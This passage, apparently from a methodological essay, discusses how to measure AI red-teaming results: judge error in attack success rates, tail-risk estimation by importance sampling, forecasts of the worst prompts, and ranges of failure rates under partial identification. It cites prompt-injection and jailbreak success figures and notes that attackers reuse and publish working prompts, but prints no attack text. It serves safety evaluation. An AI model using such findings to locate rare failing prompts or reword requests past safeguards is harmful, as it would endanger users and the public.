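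The detailed check covers one of sixteen categories, and the reviewers' readings of "borderline" are open to dispute. It still shows a problem that no interval would reveal, since running a harmless prompt a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how often the system answers that prompt. The repeated-sampling figure of 0.83 comes from the same 160 prompts. It is useful for comparing attack methods, but it shouldn't be read as the share of dangerous requests that Llama 2 would eventually answer.

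### When the judge's errors differ between systems

The success criterion causes similar problems, partly because researchers often don't state it. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. They then applied eight automated judges to the same outputs from two Llama models. One judge put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. Human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, no clear difference. The judge that rated Llama 3 safer had mostly missed fake news and fake reviews, and the one that rated Llama 2 safer had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Only the second judge's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the human labels came from one person. The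 other six judges put the two models within a percentage point of each other, so such reversals may be uncommon, but researchers who use only one judge cannot detect them.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how judge errors can separate two equally safe systems, using the formula for the expected rate, $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. In their example both systems have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The expected scores are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. Working backwards from these figures gives the error rates:

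| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The judge is more likely to flag B's outputs, whether or not they are harmful. Its overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because the extra false alarms on B offset the extra failures it catches.

With error rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled, an evaluator can invert the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supplies a confidence interval for the result, which in this notation is

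$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

With each system's own error rates, both estimates are 0.5. If the evaluator saves money by labelling only B's outputs and reusing B's error rates for A, the estimate for A is $(0.46-0.30)/0.60$, or about 0.27. The false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this amplification increases as TPR and FPR get closer together. In a case study on biology questions, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

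The size of such differences in safety tests is harder to establish. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against more than 6,000 human labels. When models received harmful requests directly, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on outputs from Gemma 27B. Accuracy over all outputs should be higher, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. This filter matters less for best-of-many scoring, which searches for outputs that a judge will flag. In one comparison, the attack that drew the most samples had the highest raw success rate but the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

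A low measured failure rate can understate the true rate if the judge misses failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, points out that when a judge reports a failure rate of 0%, this puts no upper limit on the true rate unless independent human labels show how many failures the judge misses. The usual upper limit of $3/n$ after zero failures in $n$ trials assumes that the judge misses none.

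### What the argument permits, and the release decision

An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper is more permissive. It accepts rates for a fully specified threat model, and comparisons between two kinds of harm if each rate describes the harmful requests that real users send. It also allows different test procedures, such as ones in English and French, as long as they apply the same definition of harm.

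The case against combining rates also doesn't apply to red teaming that doesn't try to measure a rate. A single confirmed failure proves that the failure can happen, whatever the sampling process. The 15 failures in batch C are enough to reject a claim that the system never misbehaves, and a developer can start fixing the cause without knowing how common it is. If the release rule forbids a certain output under any circumstances, a system that produces it once fails the rule.

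Many release rules tolerate some failures, though, so the evaluator needs to know roughly how often the system fails. Separate rates are sometimes enough. If the failure rate in every batch were reliably below 1%, the rate for any mixture of those batches would be below 1% too, and if one system had a lower rate than another in every batch, it would be safer under any mixture. In the invented data, some batch rates are above 1% and others are below it, so an evaluator who reports only the three separate rates can't say whether the rate in use is below 1%, but someone still has to decide whether to release the system.

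Whoever decides will weigh the batches somehow, perhaps by ignoring B and C as unrealistic or by reacting to the worst figure. If the report leaves out the total, that person does the weighting and may never write it down. Defenders of separate reporting can answer that the decision-maker should choose the weights, since they depend on who will use the system and for what. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported them, show why a company that wants only a coding assistant has no use for the average. Prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but where the model operates a graphical interface, it succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

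Beyer and colleagues, who criticise current practice themselves, give a more general defence of imperfect rates. Automated judges may be the only practical way to test at scale, and machine learning has advanced for years on flawed benchmarks. This defence is reasonable for research, where later work can correct a mistaken ranking, but less reassuring for a release decision, which may do harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

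A fully specified threat model is also hard to supply because it requires a goal distribution, and evaluators often don't know which requests a system will receive or how often. They can choose a distribution, such as "requests like those in batch A", but the resulting rate is only as relevant as that description. In their case study of repeated sampling, Chouldechova and colleagues assume for simplicity that the test prompts are drawn from the goal distribution, which the modellers also assume.

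## The case for estimating the worst prompts rather than the average

Some evaluators avoid having to weight prompts by not estimating an average. They argue that when people use a system billions of times, or deliberately try to make it fail, an average over an arbitrary list of prompts matters less than the *tail*, meaning the prompts with the highest failure rates and the harmful outputs that a prompt produces only rarely.

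### When a small failure rate matters

By the earlier formula $1-(1-p)^K$, a prompt that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 99.5% chance of passing a 50-run test, but someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

The average still matters. If each user sends a request once, the expected number of failures is the number of requests times the average failure rate in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses a similar product to estimate incidents at scale. At a million requests a day and an average failure rate of one in a million, we should expect one failure a day, regardless of which prompts cause it. The worst prompts matter more when someone can repeat a request, when even one failure would be a disaster, or when the test set is too small to contain the prompts that cause most of the failures.

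Suppose system X fails half the time on 3% of prompts and never on the rest, while system Y fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt. X's average failure rate is 1.5%, fifteen times Y's. But if an evaluator runs each prompt 1,000 times, X fails at least once on 3% of prompts and Y on 63%. For a given average failure rate, the share of prompts with at least one failure is highest when all prompts have the same failure rate, because extra runs can't add prompts that never fail to that share, and prompts that fail often are usually counted after a few runs.

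### Ten thousand outputs per request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one output by always taking the most likely next word, and then 10,000 outputs by sampling at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one output each | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
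|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 outputs per request.

Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature, and some from the automated judge, which Angell and colleagues list as a possible source of error. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for 63% of requests that never fail. Olmo's result is somewhat reassuring here. Even if every request flagged for Olmo were a false alarm, errors spread evenly over the requests would amount to only about one output in 50,000. The same error rate would account for about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.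 (The judge could still make more mistakes on Llama's outputs than on Olmo's.)

### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 outputs for each of 313 requests produces over three million outputs per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method for rare events. The evaluator samples from a second system that fails more often, then corrects for the difference between the two systems.

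Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the tested system produces output $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the second system does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. From $k$ outputs of the second system, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the tested system fails once in 10,000 runs, the second system fails once in ten, and every failing output is 1,000 times more likely under the second system. A sample of 500 outputs from the second system will contain about 50 failures. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the tested system's estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. A direct sample of 500 outputs from the tested system would probably contain no failures.

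The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true rate. A failing output $x$ is sampled with probability $Q(x)$ and weighted by $P(x)/Q(x)$, so it contributes $P(x)$ on average, and the contributions of all failing outputs add up to the failure rate. This holds only if the second system can produce every failure that the tested system can. An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. If the second system seldom produces a kind of failure that the tested system produces more often, most samples will miss it and give too low a rate, while an occasional sample will include it with a very large weight.

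In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. It also did at least as well as direct sampling in tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, with the largest gains where failures were rarest. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators of a closed system can't use it in this form. Small estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues report one failure rate of 5 in a trillion, but they checked the method against direct samples of 10,000 outputs, which provide little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000.

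Importance sampling requires no assumption about where future prompts will come from, because each estimate covers a single prompt, but a small change in wording can make that estimate useless. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewrites often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite.

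Sampling 100 outputs directly for each of 100 requests confirmed the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful output for 11% of the requests in their original wording, but for 61% in the rewrite with the highest estimated rate. An attacker who can try 25 wordings may therefore gain more than one who sends the original wording 25 times as often.

### A guaranteed lower bound

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on a prompt's failure rate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the exact probability of that output. An evaluator can add up the probabilities of the different failing outputs they find. The total cannot exceed the failure rate, because the failure rate also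 includes any failing outputs the evaluator hasn't found.

Unlike a 95% confidence interval, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, this bound is never false. It holds however the evaluator searched for the failures, though a poor search gives a low bound.

With 1,000 generated tokens per experiment, direct sampling found no failures, so the lower end of its Clopper-Pearson interval was zero. For a request to Llama 3.2 3B about robbing a bank, Nazeri and colleagues obtained lower bounds of up to about one in 750,000, while the upper end of the direct-sampling interval was around 10%. For a chemistry request to Phi-4, their highest lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion, while the upper end of the interval was between about 25% and 28%. The Phi-4 interval is so wide because 1,000 tokens produced only about a dozen complete outputs. A larger direct sample would lower the upper end but still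 be very unlikely to contain a one-in-a-million failure.

These lower bounds disprove a claim that the model never fails on the prompt, but they don't show that the failure rate is high enough to matter. An evaluator who wants to show that the rate is low needs an upper bound. The guarantee also depends on how failure is defined. In several of the experiments, an output counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so the bound is on how often those terms appear, whether or not the output would help anyone do harm. Like importance sampling, the method covers only one prompt at a time, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

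### From 100 attempts to 1,000

An evaluator who has run each prompt 100 times may want to know how many prompts would fail at least once in 1,000 runs. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* answers this by assuming that the prompts' failure rates follow a Beta distribution. If $A(n)$ is the any-failure rate after $n$ runs, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

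$$A(N) \approx 1 - \big(1-A(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The share of prompts that have not yet failed shrinks as the number of runs grows. How fast it shrinks depends on $\alpha$, one of the two parameters of the Beta distribution. When $\alpha$ is small, many prompts have failure rates close to zero, so the share shrinks slowly.

The paper tests the method on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.0 points. The simpler method does badly because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

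In all twelve combinations, however, the attacks eventually succeeded on more than 70% of requests, so the results are only weak evidence that the method works for systems that rarely fail. The invented data set shows how the method could go wrong. After 50 runs per prompt, its any-failure rate is 20%. With the Beta model fitted earlier, for which $\alpha$ is 0.23, the formula predicts about 60% after 1,000 runs. But that model fitted badly, because no prompt failed between one and three times. If the 32 clean prompts can never fail, the rate will stay at 20%. If each of them fails 0.1% of the time, the rate will reach about 70% after 1,000 runs, and there would still have been a one-in-five chance of seeing no failures in their 1,600 runs so far. The data do little to distinguish these possibilities, but more runs of the same prompts would distinguish them.

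The forecast applies to further attempts on requests like those tested. According to the paper, the fitted parameters describe the chosen set of requests and may differ for another set.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the failure rate of the worst prompt among many that nobody has tested. They estimate a failure rate $p$ for each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$, then for high scores

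$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. About one prompt in $n$ should score above the level where $S = 1/n$, so the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts is $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the worst failure rate by the same proportion. If the worst prompt in 100 fails once in $10^6$ runs and the worst in 1,000 fails once in $10^4$, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives about 2.7, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should fail about 0.2% of the time. One more step gives 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

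In the main tests, a language model wrote requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Some were much further off, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. Most of these tests forecast the probability of one specified harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test based on sampled outputs, the method was right 75% of the time about when the worst request would fail in more than half its runs.

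Angell and colleagues also use a simpler forecast that doesn't extrapolate a line. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test prompts have failure rates no higher than $\tau$, the forecast probability that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a failure rate above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The method cannot predict a failure rate higher than the highest one in the test. They tried it on the 7,725 rewritten requests, using a random 30% to forecast the other 70%, and it worked well. But each request had 25 rewrites, so a random split puts versions of almost every request in both parts. The experiment supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests more than for new kinds of request.

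Both forecasts assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution, but they can fail even when this is true. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts drawn from actual use will probably include none of them, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. The line through the highest test scores then describes a different kind of prompt from these rare ones. The forecast also requires the pattern to remain a straight line far beyond the test data, and for many common distributions it doesn't.

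Schwarzer and Niekum tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, they split 2,300 prompts at random into 250 for the test and 2,050 for later use, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They picked that example to show a large error, but because the split was random, a change in the source of the prompts can't explain it. They propose training the model itself until its failures follow the line. In a toy password-guarding task, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A developer could do this, but an outside evaluator has to work with the system as it is.

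### How similar are future prompts to past ones?

For ordinary use, recent prompts may be a fairly good guide to how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies against 35.2 after release. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had been perfect.

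That result concerns average rates from one model version to the next. Prompts may change more over longer periods, and *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) recommends treating evaluation as forecasting a changing series because text shifts over time. Williams and colleagues also say that traditional stress tests remain crucial for tail risks. A random sample of traffic contains few extreme prompts, and the prompts that matter most may not have been written yet.

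The assumption of a common source is even less plausible when attackers are involved. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, but they did not test their forecasts under those conditions. Someone who finds a prompt that works will probably send it again and may publish it, so its share of queries can rise from zero to a substantial level without any change in the system.

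### What a single failure proves

Evaluators who search for the worst prompts can reply that a confirmed failure is valid evidence of what the system can do, wherever the prompt came from, provided that the test conditions match those of the deployed system. Nazeri and colleagues' bound extends this argument from whether a failure can happen to how likely it is on a single prompt, and their search doesn't require the prompts to resemble those in real use.

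The reply is strongest when the concern is a determined attacker. In the invented data set, the worst prompt failed in 9 of 50 runs. If its true failure rate is 18%, an attacker who knows the prompt and sends it ten times has about an 86% chance of getting at least one failure. Even if the true rate is 9%, near the bottom of the binomial interval, the chance is about 61%. The attacker's chance is the same even if the evaluator went looking for bad prompts or ordinary users never send them.

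A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Jones and colleagues note that searches can miss failures by looking in the wrong place or stopping at a poor solution, and can also find failures too rare to occur in practice. A found failure therefore gives a lower bound on the failure rate in use only if someone knows how common the prompt is. If prompts with an 18% failure rate make up a share $f$ of use, they add $0.18f$ to the overall rate, so they would have to make up about 5.6% of use to raise it above 1% on their own.

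## The case for reporting a range of rates

An evaluator who doesn't know how common a failing prompt is can still calculate the failure rate in use for every frequency consistent with the evidence. The smallest and largest results are the *lower rate* and the *upper rate*. Supporters of reporting both argue that when the evidence is consistent with more than one distribution, picking one adds an assumption that readers can't see from a single figure.

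The invented data show how much the choice can matter. Suppose an evaluator has no idea how often users send requests like those in batches A, B and C, and so weights the three batches equally. The average rate is then 4.0%. A colleague with the same evidence might first separate the requests written from a threat list (A) from those collected because they caused failures (B and C), give each group half the weight, and split the second half equally between B and C. That gives 3.1%. The two figures differ only because the evaluators grouped the requests differently. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues against requiring a precise probability for every hypothesis, saying that anyone who meets this requirement is "not giving evidence its due".

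### Sets of distributions and partial identification

The encyclopedia illustrates the alternative with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Keeping every possible proportion, rather than guessing one, gives a *set of distributions*. Red has a probability of one third in all of them, while blue and yellow each range from zero to two thirds. The probabilities of blue and yellow always add up to two thirds, and recording only their separate ranges would lose that information.

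Philosophers call such a set a *credal set* and usually require it to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set also belongs to it. When new evidence arrives, one updates each distribution by the ordinary rules of probability.

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* helped to establish the field of imprecise probability, distinguished cases where a correct probability exists but nobody knows it from cases where the evidence is too thin for any single probability to be right. If a system is already in use, the developer could learn last month's mix of requests from good logs. Before release, no such mix exists yet, and the future one depends partly on whom the developer sells to.

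Economists study the same problem as *partial identification*, where even unlimited data of the kind collected would leave a range of values possible. Charles Manski developed much of this work, and missing data are a standard example. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive his result for customer ratings. Very pleased or very angry customers may be more likely to leave a rating, so the average of the submitted ratings can be wrong, and collecting more ratings in the same way won't correct it. But the average over all customers must lie between what it would be if every missing rating were the lowest possible and what it would be if every one were the highest. On a scale from 1 to 5 with 30% of ratings missing, these bounds are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points apart.

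The bounds are also *sharp*, which means every value between them fits the data under some allowed distribution. Only a further assumption or a different kind of data can narrow them.

### Three ranges for the invented data

The same reasoning gives ranges for the failure rate in use. The calculations below treat the observed failure rates as exact, leaving sampling error until afterwards.

**Unknown batch weights.** If every request in use resembles one of the three batches, the failure rate is a weighted average of 0.4%, 5.5% and 6.0%. A weighted average can't fall outside the figures it averages, so with no knowledge of the weights the range is 0.4–6.0%. If the evaluator knows that at least 90% of requests resemble batch A, the rate is highest when the other 10% all resemble batch C:

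$$0.9 \times 0.4\% + 0.1 \times 6.0\% = 0.96\%.$$

The range shrinks to 0.4–0.96%, with its upper end just below the 1% threshold. This assumes that the tested prompts in each batch fail, on average, as often as the requests they represent.

**An uncovered share.** Some requests may resemble nothing in the test set. If they make up a share $u$ of use, the test provides no evidence about them, and their failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. With $L$ and $U$ for the lower and upper rates on the covered part, the range for all use is

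$$\big[(1-u)\,L,\;\; (1-u)\,U + u\big].$$

This is Manski's result for missing data, with the uncovered requests in place of the silent customers. If batch A is at least 90% of the covered part and $u$ is 5%, the range is 0.38–5.9%. Most of the upper rate comes from the uncovered 5%. The upper rate would stay below 1% only if the uncovered share were under 0.04%, or about one request in 2,500.

**A limit on each prompt's weight.** An evaluator who distrusts the batches as categories can reason about single prompts. Each of the 40 prompts makes up 1/40 of the test. Suppose that requests like prompt $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of use, and that this share differs from 1/40 by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, the *weight limit*:

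$$\frac{1}{40\,\Gamma} \le w_i \le \frac{\Gamma}{40}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The upper rate comes from putting as much weight as the limits allow on the prompts that failed most often. With $\Gamma = 2$, the eight failing prompts can all have double weight. They then make up 40% of use, the 32 clean prompts make up the other 60%, and the failure rate doubles from 3% to 6%. Halving the weight of the failing prompts gives the lower rate, 1.5%.

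With $\Gamma = 5$, the lower rate is 3%/5, or 0.6%. The upper rate is 13.5% rather than 15%, because each clean prompt must keep at least a fifth of its test weight. Together the clean prompts keep 16% of use, which leaves 84% for the eight failing prompts. The six worst get their maximum of 12.5% each, or 75% in total. The next worst gets 8.5%, and the last gets its minimum of 0.5%.

| Assumption about use | Failure rate in use | Compared with 1% |
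|---|---|---|
| Any mix of batches A, B and C | 0.4–6.0% | could be either side |
| At least 90% like batch A | 0.4–0.96% | below |
| 5% uncovered, and at least 90% of the rest like A | 0.38–5.9% | could be either side |
| Each prompt's weight within a factor of 2 | 1.5–6.0% | above |
| Each prompt's weight within a factor of 5 | 0.6–13.5% | could be either side |

The verdicts "above" and "below" come from the same 2,000 runs but rest on assumptions that can't both be true, so they don't contradict each other. If 90% of use resembles batch A, then B and C together fall from half of the test to at most a tenth of use, a factor of at least five. The mix used earlier, with 90% like A, 8% like B and 2% like C, exceeds the limit of $\Gamma = 5$, since each batch C prompt would fall from 2.5% of the test to 0.4% of use, a factor of 6.25. A weight limit assumes that the test roughly resembles use,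 which may not be true of a test assembled by looking for failures.

### Adding sampling error

The observed rates are estimates, so both ends of each range are uncertain. With $\Gamma = 2$, the lower rate is half the pooled rate and the upper rate is twice the pooled rate. The pooled rate has a standard error of 0.98 percentage points if the prompts count as a sample, so the two ends have standard errors of 0.49 and 1.96 points. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors, as in an ordinary 95% interval, gives a range of 0.5–9.8%.

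Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that this interval is wider than necessary if the aim is to cover the true rate rather than the whole range. If the range is wide, the true rate can be near only one end. If it is near the upper end, the interval may stop too low to include it but will almost never start too high. The whole 5% allowance for error can therefore go to one side, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645 and narrows the interval to 0.7–9.2%.

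Unlike the range of 1.5–6.0%, the interval is not entirely above the 1% threshold. If the evaluator cares only about requests like these 40 prompts, the pooled rate's standard error is 0.36 points and the interval starts at 1.2%, which is above the threshold.

The smaller multiplier fails when the range is narrow. If the two ends coincide, 1.645 standard errors on each side give an ordinary 90% interval, and the evaluator who knows less about use ends up with the narrower interval. To prevent this, Imbens and Manski choose the multiplier $C$ by solving

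$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95,$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated width of the range, $\sigma$ is the larger of the two standard errors, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The solution moves smoothly from 1.96 for a range of zero width to 1.645 for a wide one. For the range 0.4–0.96%, the standard errors are about 0.40 and 0.52 points, $C$ is about 1.67, and the interval runs from zero to about 1.8%. Even an evaluator who is sure that 90% of use resembles batch A therefore can't conclude that the rate is below 1%. (These figures are rough, because the normal approximation is poor with so few failing prompts.)

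Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's method depends on a condition they had not stated, which is that the estimate of the range's width must be unusually accurate when the true width is close to zero. The condition matters little for a range as wide as 1.5–6.0%, but more for one that an evaluator has narrowed almost to a point.

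### Ignorance that fades with data

Not every range of probabilities describes an unknown sampling process. Walley also devised a method for an evaluator who knows how the runs came about but has no idea what failure rate to expect. Like Longjohn and colleagues' prior, Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model*, from 1996, adds imaginary runs to the data. It adds $s$ of them, usually one or two, and leaves their outcomes open. After $x$ failures in $N$ real runs, the estimated failure rate lies between

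$$\frac{x}{N+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{x+s}{N+s}.$$

The lower figure assumes that none of the imaginary runs failed, and the upper figure that all of them did. The width of the range is $s/(N+s)$. With no data, the range is 0–100%. The width shrinks towards zero as real runs accumulate.

With $s = 2$, a prompt that never failed in 50 runs gets a range of 0–3.8%, and the worst prompt in the invented data gets 17.3–21.2%. Applied to all 2,000 runs at once, the model gives 3.0–3.1%. These are ranges of estimates and don't allow for sampling error. The main reason to distrust the last one, though, is that the model treats the 2,000 runs as draws from the population of interest, and the width of the range reflects only what the evaluator didn't know before testing. The range of 0.4–6.0% reflects uncertainty about how the test relates to use, and its calculation doesn't involve $N$ or $s$.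 Reporting 3.0–3.1% as the range for use would leave out that uncertainty.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Engineers who assess software for reactors and vehicles have a related method, *conservative Bayesian inference*. Researchers at City, University of London, including Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, developed it because experts can rarely supply a full prior distribution but can often defend one or two statements about it. Assessors using the method consider every prior that fits those statements and report the most pessimistic conclusion.

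*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) grew out of a problem in licensing the UK's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain.

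A short calculation shows the danger. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and is willing to say nothing more. The worst distribution that fits this belief puts 99% of the probability on exactly one in 100,000 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

$$0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \approx 1\%,$$

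ten times the "conservative" figure of one in 1,000. This is the formula for the uncovered share again, with the expert's doubt in the place of $u$. There is one large difference, however. Testing quickly reduces the doubt, because a system that always fails would fail its first test, whereas tests of familiar requests reveal nothing about unfamiliar ones.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, work out how fast the doubt shrinks. Their theorem can be applied to the 1% threshold. Suppose an evaluator can test requests drawn at random from real use and is 90% confident beforehand, perhaps because of an earlier version's record, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability on exactly 0.1%, which makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a good system. It puts the other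 10% just above the threshold of 1%, which makes a clean record as likely as possible for an unacceptable system. After $n$ runs without a failure, confidence that the rate is at most 1% is at least

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.999^n}{0.9 \times 0.999^n + 0.1 \times 0.99^n}.$$

This confidence reaches 95% after 83 clean runs. If the evaluator's prior confidence is 10%, reaching 95% takes 569. The exact zero-failure rule, which uses no prior belief, requires 299. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for the claim that self-driving cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Supporting that claim would take 69 million fatality-free miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer, 476 million with 10%, and 275 million by the classical method.

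The worst-case method can thus require less testing than the classical one, but the reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, which someone has to justify. The method also can't support a stricter claim than that belief. However many clean runs the evaluator collects, the worst prior never gives any confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, because the stated belief places no probability there.

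A variant starts with some confidence that the software has no faults at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how to combine that confidence with a period without failures to make a worst-case prediction. If the confidence is 90% and 1,000 demands have passed without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also pass is at least about 97%. Initial confidence that there are no faults is hard to defend for language models, because they sample their words at random.

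None of these calculations accounts for an unknown sampling process. Bishop and colleagues note that 4,602 demands without failure give 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 1,000 only if each test case had the same chance of selection as in real use and the judge made no mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also assume that testing matches expected use. An evaluator can't fix the invented data set by choosing a pessimistic prior, because the problem is how the prompts were selected.

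A worst case is also only the worst of the cases the analyst thought to include. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a program in a self-driving car that decides whether to intervene, and can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. After a long clean record, it fails once. An assessor whose log records only "one failure" can regain the earlier confidence after enough further clean operation, but one who knows that the failure was a false alarm, and whose beliefs concern only the total failure rate, can never regain it. Those beliefs allow that a sufficiently reliable program might almost never raise false alarms, in which case a single false alarm is overwhelming evidence that the program is unreliable.

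The assessor with less information therefore reaches the more optimistic "worst case". The better-informed assessor can recover too if they also assume that each type of failure has some minimum probability, however small. Safety tests could have the same problem if they record only whether a run failed, and not the type of failure, such as leaking a password or writing an insult.

### When the judge's verdicts are uncertain

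All the ranges for the invented data assume a perfect judge. Many evaluators ask several AI judges, or ask one repeatedly, hoping that the errors will cancel out. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study what repeated AI labels can establish if the errors may depend on one another in any way.

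Let $\theta$ be the share of outputs that are really failures, and let $p(v)$ be the observed frequency of a pattern of verdicts $v$, such as "two of three judges flagged it". If $q_1(v)$ is the frequency of that pattern among real failures and $q_0(v)$ its frequency among harmless outputs, then

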